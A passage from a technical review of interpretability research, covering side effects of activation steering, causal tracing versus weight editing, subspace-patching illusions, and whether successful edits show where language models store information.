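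Steering two behaviours can have opposite effects on each other. For example, let the steering vectors be $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$, let the scoring directions be $r_A = (1, -0.5)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 1)$, and suppose the layers between steering and scoring leave the vectors unchanged. Steering A then raises B by 0.5, while steering B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine similarity between the steering vectors is 0 in either order.

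In the 10 percent of cases with the largest forecasts, the method predicted the right sign 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. When Ong and colleagues ranked the side effects of a new vector, the forecast correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39 on average, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Two halves of the measured data correlated at 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecast missed much of the predictable variation.

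The method was worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple list of the behaviours that generally respond most to steering, though making that list requires steered runs. The main results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that could be recognized reliably from the states. Forecasts this accurate can help researchers decide what to test but can't replace testing.

The language model's scores are also open to doubt. A second model's scores correlated closely with them (0.93), but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of 15 main behaviours. Some measured side effects may therefore not match what people mean by the names of those behaviours.

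### Other models and longer conversations

A vector or method that works in one model may fail in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method patches in a state that represents a task, as in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Another method, function vectors, sums the average outputs of selected attention heads and adds the result to a state.

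Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse, even though the researchers searched over every layer and, for function vectors, tried strengths from 0.5 to 64 and up to 1,024 heads. The third method, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of late and early layers without editing activations. It raised Llama 7B's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26 to 32 percent but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44 to 39 percent. These experiments mainly measured the intended effect, but they show why side-effect results from one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

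Even within one model, the same vector can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B just before it answered yes-or-no questions in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. The vector was derived from general factual questions and was meant to push the model towards "yes".

With no earlier conversation, the direction had roughly that effect on questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. The researchers then placed a prewritten conversation before the questions. In it, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After this conversation, the same direction pushed the answers towards "no".

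The reversal didn't occur with a different conversation, about whether the model was conscious, so a long context alone doesn't explain it. Steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's states to separate factual from non-factual answers. By the end of each conversation, its results had reversed for questions on the topic discussed, but not for general questions. The states came from when the model was processing the answer, whereas the steering took place before it, so the classifier results don't directly explain the reversal in steering. They do suggest that checking a direction on general questions can miss changes specific to a conversation.

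### Boosting one sense of a word

One recent design, *STR* (2026), tries to limit side effects by replacing the feed-forward computation at the steering layer with a trained substitute meant to preserve other behaviour. In tests with three steering methods and three models, it could reduce safety side effects while keeping effective control of the target behaviour. STR adds a trained component to the model, so it does more than temporarily edit activations.

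Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, also add a trained component, but use it to make a much narrower edit. The component runs beside SmolLM2-360M, a small decoder whose weights stay frozen. It gives each token several vectors that roughly correspond to different meanings, and adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the model's final state. For "article", one vector is close to words about published writing and another to words about law.

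To strengthen one meaning by a factor $b$, the edit adds

$$\Delta h = g\,(b-1)\,C\,E$$

where $E$ is the vector for that meaning, $C$ is the weight it receives at the position where the model predicts the answer, and $g$ is the overall strength of the component. Because this edit comes after the last layer, it can influence later text only by changing the next word.

Cruz and Aji tested the edit on 5,161 prompts that ask for a substitute for a word in context. They increased one meaning by 20 percent and measured the change in the log of the total probability of human-suggested substitutes, weighting each substitute by the number of people who suggested it. They also measured KL divergence after the edit, whereas REMEDI penalized it during training.

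| How the meaning was chosen | Change in log probability | Cases with an increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| using people's answers | +0.00164 | 100% | 0.00000057 |
| using the model's own top predictions | +0.00111 | 89.8% | 0.00000071 |
| by the size of its contribution | +0.000005 | 49.6% | 0.00000082 |
| at random | −0.000008 | 50.6% | 0.00000011 |

Choosing the meaning by the model's own predictions had over 200 times the effect of choosing it by size, with slightly less KL divergence. But a change of 0.00111 in log probability would raise a probability of 10 percent to only 10.01 percent, so the divergence is tiny partly because the edit has so little effect.

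A stronger edit might still be selective. The logits change in proportion to $b-1$, and for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of $b-1$. Raising the substitutes' probability by a tenth would take an edit about 86 times as large, which by this approximation would produce a still small divergence of about 0.005 nats. But that edit would multiply the chosen meaning by about 18, and the approximation might no longer hold there.

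### Computing an edit along an isolated path

In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) try to make an edit more precise by calculating it without most of the surrounding text. For example, to change the model's completion of "The Space Needle is in downtown" from "Seattle" to "Paris", they would calculate an edit to the state at "Needle" in four steps.

1. Run "is in downtown" on its own up to the layer of the edit.
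2. Place the state from "Needle" before these words and continue through the remaining layers. "Needle" can attend only to itself, while the later words can attend to it and to one another in the usual order.
3. Calculate the log-odds of "Paris" at the last position, and the gradient that shows how each number in the state at "Needle" affects them.
4. Change the state along this gradient by the amount expected to produce the desired log-odds.

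If $S$ is the current log-odds, $S^*$ the desired value and $g$ the gradient, the new state is

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{S^* - S}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,g$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To raise the probability of "Paris" from 1 to 99 percent, the log-odds have to rise by 9.2. With a gradient of length 2, the edit has length 4.6. With a gradient of length 0.5, it has length 18.4, so the method makes its largest edits where the answer is least sensitive to the state. The formula also assumes that the log-odds change in a straight line, which becomes less reliable as the edit grows.

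The researchers then put the edited state back into an ordinary run with the full text. On four text tasks and one image task, these edits moved the model's predictions further towards the new words, on average, than edits based on other methods of reading concepts from states. The isolated calculation therefore produces edits that work in the normal model, but their effects can spread there because nothing in the ordinary run blocks them.

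The main score also leaves out most possible side effects. It is half the difference between the change in the new word's probability and the change in the old word's. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.5 to 0 while "Paris" stays at 0, the score is 0.25, although the edit has failed to produce "Paris" and the lost probability could have gone to any other word. One could test containment by applying the edit to prompts that ask when the Space Needle opened or how tall it is, and measuring the KL divergence from the unedited predictions.

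## Does a successful edit show where information is stored?

If an edit at one token changes an answer as intended, that does not by itself show that the model stores the information there. That conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| the state contains the information | train a classifier or another network to read it | McCoy and colleagues reconstructed whole sentences from the full stop |
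| the model uses it | remove it and see whether predictions get worse | erasing number at the noun lowered BERT's accuracy by 27 to 32 points in early layers |
| changing it is enough to change the answer | replace or reverse it | patching the last position made a model answer a different question |
| the model keeps it there and nowhere else | edit the other places too, alone and together | BERT fails this test at layer 8, where erasing number at the noun hardly matters |

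A state can contain information that the model doesn't use. Cheng and Zhang could identify a task perfectly from a state, but destroying that state didn't hurt the model's performance. An edit can also change an answer without changing anything the model normally relies on. Adding a large enough vector for "Paris" to the final state makes a model answer "Paris" to any question, but this doesn't show how the model recalls the location of the Eiffel Tower.

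Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the fourth claim on truthfulness. An earlier method had selected the 16 of 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B (2023) where classifiers could best separate true from false answers. Adding a vector to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it seems, because the method computed its vectors from the same activations it used to select the heads and may have produced poor vectors for the others.

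Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often worked as well as the selected set, and both were about as effective as training an edit to the attention outputs of every layer. Of 24 heads tested one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of the five had done well in the classifier test.

These edits were more flexible than an ordinary patch. Each changed only the chosen heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all heads in the layer, and it was trained on examples of truthful answers. The result is strong evidence against inferring a location from the success of a trained edit. It is weaker evidence against inferring one from successful patching, which inserts only activations the model computed on another text.

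Even testing every place separately may not settle the fourth claim. Kadu and colleagues calculate how much such tests miss in an idealised case, where activations at several places affect one another linearly and the output is a cubic polynomial in all of them. With five places, the polynomial has 56 coefficients, but editing one place at a time can determine only 16 independent combinations of them. The rest concern interactions that appear only when several places change together.

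### Causal tracing and weight edits

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to make a lasting change to a model. Their method, ROME, edits one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, at a depth where tracing effects are large on average. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the effect of restoring five neighbouring feed-forward outputs and took the largest value over all tokens. They also edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers and scored the result as

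$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8, a score of 0.875.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. It was close to zero at most other layers. The researchers also tried to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect, or both.

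| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| layer edited | 94.7% |
| tracing effect | 1.6% |
| both | 94.8% |

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and over 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7 percent of variation explained by the choice of layer may largely reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest.

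The conclusion also holds for editing methods other than ROME. Hase and colleagues tested four methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the researchers used only the tracing effect at the last subject token.

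Tracing helped most in a task that closely resembled it. The researchers added noise to the subject, as in tracing, and edited the weights so that the model would still give the right answer. Tracing added about 3 percentage points with fine-tuning methods in this task, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments, but knowing the layer was still far more useful.

### Is tracing uninformative, or does it answer another question?

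These results could mean that causal tracing reveals little about where facts are stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring facts in models, gives a supporting example. Tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for the wording "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. Three prompts are only an illustration, but if the weights stored this fact in one layer, rewording the prompt shouldn't move the tracing peak by eight layers.

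Hase and colleagues instead favour the view that tracing finds where states carry information about the fact during a run, while editing finds where a change can best alter the answer. These places can differ because all layers add to the same state. For example, an edit at layer 6 can add enough evidence for "Rome" to outweigh the evidence for "Paris" from other layers.

A later experiment supports this reading by examining tokens and layers separately. Park and Jo changed the weights of two masked diffusion models using states from different tokens. Editing worked best at the last subject token, which tracing had also identified as the most important. It still worked well at the first subject token but was much less effective after the subject. The most effective layers partly overlapped with those found by tracing. Tracing thus appears useful for choosing a token but poor for choosing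 a layer, although this experiment compared averages, not individual facts.

If tracing and editing test different things, a mismatch between their results doesn't refute tracing, and a successful weight edit can't confirm a tracing result, although researchers had often used edits as confirmation.

### A patch through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a subspace patch can succeed through activations that normally contribute nothing. Their smallest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input $x$, the hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$. The output is

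$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so it always equals the input. The signal passes through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the network is processing the input 1, and an experimenter patches in values from a run on 5.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units | Output |
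|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch acts along a direction that combines the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, raising each by 2. The change in the first unit has no effect on the output, but the change in the second adds 4. An experimenter who saw only the output might conclude that this direction normally carries the signal.

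Feed-forward layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each one computes 3,072 numbers and converts them to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 perpendicular directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encoded whether the repeated name in a sentence about Mary and John had come first or second. They used distributed alignment search at the prompt's last token, both inside the ninth layer's feed-forward part and in the state after that layer. They also tested a version of each direction without the part that later computation ignores. For the state, they counted only the queries of the three main heads that copy names as later computation.

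| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| all feed-forward activations | −8% | 0% |
| direction in the state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Replacing one direction within the feed-forward activations weakened the original answer considerably, even though replacing all of the activations slightly strengthened it. The researchers found a direction with an even larger effect after giving the layer random weights, so such a direction doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

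The direction in the state passed the same checks. Everything the model adds at a position goes into the state, so no earlier component can bypass an edit there. Edits to states, such as those Hao and Linzen made in BERT, are therefore less prone to this problem than edits inside a feed-forward layer.

The same mechanism may help explain the results on weight edits. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues changed facts by patching single feed-forward directions, and the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction. They also showed that a closely related edit to one direction can approximate ROME's edit in many middle layers. Without its ignored part, that approximation had rewrite scores below 0.001. ROME could therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway in a layer that never held the fact.

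### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a direction that faithfully represents a feature will usually have an ignored part. A weaker effect without that part would then be little evidence of an illusion.

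Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal. Removing the ignored part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation a patch along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the direction at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the shortfall, although they expected it to make the shortfall larger.

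The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because only one direction affects the output of such a small network. The toy example therefore shows how the problem can arise, but not whether the proposed test can detect it.

Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. The feed-forward direction switched only 4.2 percent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that if the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, this would count as a reduction of about 50 percent in the logit difference. That example makes the measured effect look smaller than it was. GPT-2 Small normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing that average logit difference by 46.7 percent would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1. Several components with such an effect could together switch the answer.

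In the fact experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may do nothing more than produce one particular answer. The name experiment doesn't have this problem, because its tests used new names and sentence templates.

The comparison with the whole layer still holds despite these objections. If replacing all of a layer's activations doesn't push the answer towards the other name but replacing one direction does, the effect depends on a combination of activations that neither original run contained. The layer might contain two useful signals that normally cancel, but this is less convincing because similar directions also appear in a layer with random weights. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction isn't discredited just because part of it doesn't affect the output, and that a direction needs testing on new examples.

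### Tests with planted pathways

Researchers can't easily tell how often trained edits take such routes, because they don't know the model's true mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* addresses this by adding artificial pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but an unusual state can activate them. Switching them off shows whether an edit depended on them.

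Three of the four types of pathway made individual neurons behave unusually. When distributed alignment search was used to change "he" to "she" or the reverse with these pathways present, they supplied over half of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of successful edits. For subject-verb agreement, they did so in 0.2 to 7 percent of successful edits in GPT-2 Small and 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The study attributes GPT-2's low figures to its strong natural signal for agreement.

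These figures show how readily training finds a shortcut, but not how often models contain one. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers barred the search from the known direction and from one or four of the main directions of variation, about 30 percent of the successful agreement edits relied heavily on such neurons.

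The true rate of misleading successes could be higher than 0.8 percent, because the check can miss them. In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80 to 94 percent of cases when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

### States the model never produces

An edit can also mislead by creating a state that no text would produce. Training shapes how a model responds to states that text does produce, so its response to other states may not reflect normal computation.

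Patching in real values can still create unnatural states. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) creates (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that, for most shapes, patching coordinates will eventually produce such points. It also shows that average difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search produced unnatural states in practice.

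A departure from the model's usual activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If it activates an otherwise unused pathway, the edit may still show that a direction can control behaviour, but it's poor evidence about how the model normally works.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same state as steering does. Intuitively, there are only countably many prompts but a continuum of possible states, so adding a vector to the state produced by one prompt has essentially no chance of giving a state produced by another. Even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one position, the states at the next position almost surely differ.

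Failing to match a natural state exactly shows little, because a difference of a billionth is enough to prevent a match. Mishra and colleagues therefore searched for prompts in three models that produced states close to the steered ones, but the closest they found were still far away. Steering can thus show what someone with access to a model's activations can make it do, but not that any prompt would have the same effect.

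The direction of an edit matters as well as its size. If natural states lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested this with distributions whose means ranged from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line produced predictions unlike the target distributions, while steering along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the targets. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also found that edits along such a curve gave more natural outputs.

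Some edits keep activations close to their normal variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured this for steering, patching and noise in Gemma 3. The edited states were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Their cosine similarity to the originals exceeded 0.99, but the natural range began at 0.997, so some edited states may have fallen outside it. Edits at two neighbouring positions moved the states by similar amounts but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. This is more convincing evidence than the length and similarity measurements, because general disruption can't easily explain the difference.

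An edit's distance from natural states is, on its own, a poor warning that the edit succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, successful edits that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did, possibly because the planted pathway lets a small change alter the model's decision.

Later layers may also undo part of an edit. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that natural states lie in separate regions, and that later layers pull disturbed states towards these regions. It proposes that steering works by pushing a state from one region into another. If so, an edited state could look unnatural at first but ordinary a few layers later, and a slightly weaker edit might have almost no effect.

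The effect of a large patch is also harder to attribute to one component, because interactions with other components grow with the size of the patch, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). For example, if an output is the product of two activations, raising the first from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the output when the second is 1, but 4 when the second is 2. Patching between similar texts reduces this problem, because the model responds more linearly to small changes.

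### Stored, assembled or in transit

A state exists only while the model processes a text, so any fact the model retains between texts must be stored in its weights. During a run, the model assembles information at a position when its layers add information that the state there didn't already hold. Information is in transit while attention copies it from one position to another.

Wu and colleagues trained edits to reverse whether GPT-2 Small treated the repeated name as first or second. At the last token, these edits worked in about 11 percent of cases before the ninth layer and about 70 percent after it. Editing only the ninth layer's attention output worked in 48 percent, but editing any single head's output never worked. An edit across the 16 preceding tokens, one layer earlier, worked in only 3 percent. The information apparently became available as a single direction only when several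 heads combined their outputs at the last token.

The distinction leads to different answers for a fact and for grammatical number.

| | "The Space Needle is in downtown" | "The author that the teachers admire" |
|---|---|---|
| stored in the weights | the link between the Space Needle and Seattle | that "author" is singular and that singular subjects take "is" |
| assembled at a position | the building's attributes at "Needle", then the answer at "downtown" | the choice of a singular verb at "admire" |
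| in transit | information about the building, from "Needle" to "downtown" | the subject's number, from "author" to "admire", directly or through other words |

Suppose that replacing the state at "Needle" with one from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris". The new state was then enough to determine the answer from that layer on. It might already have contained "Paris", or it might only have identified the tower, with a later attention head supplying the city.

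The patch also doesn't show which weights supplied the information. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that patching activations finds where information takes effect during a run, such as where the model routes or combines it, which need not be its source in the weights. A successful weight edit doesn't show where information is stored either, because ROME can succeed at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Geva and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they removed early feed-forward outputs, the state at the subject lost most of the subject's attributes. But this identifies a group of ten layers that the model needs to produce those attributes, not the particular weights that hold one fact.

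For "The author that the teachers admire", the weights contain general knowledge about the word "author" and about agreement, but the sentence determines which noun is the subject. An edit at "author" can change the verb only while other positions still need to get the subject's grammatical number from that token. In BERT, they no longer needed to after a certain point in the layers, so a claim about where the model stores the number must specify both the layer and the token.
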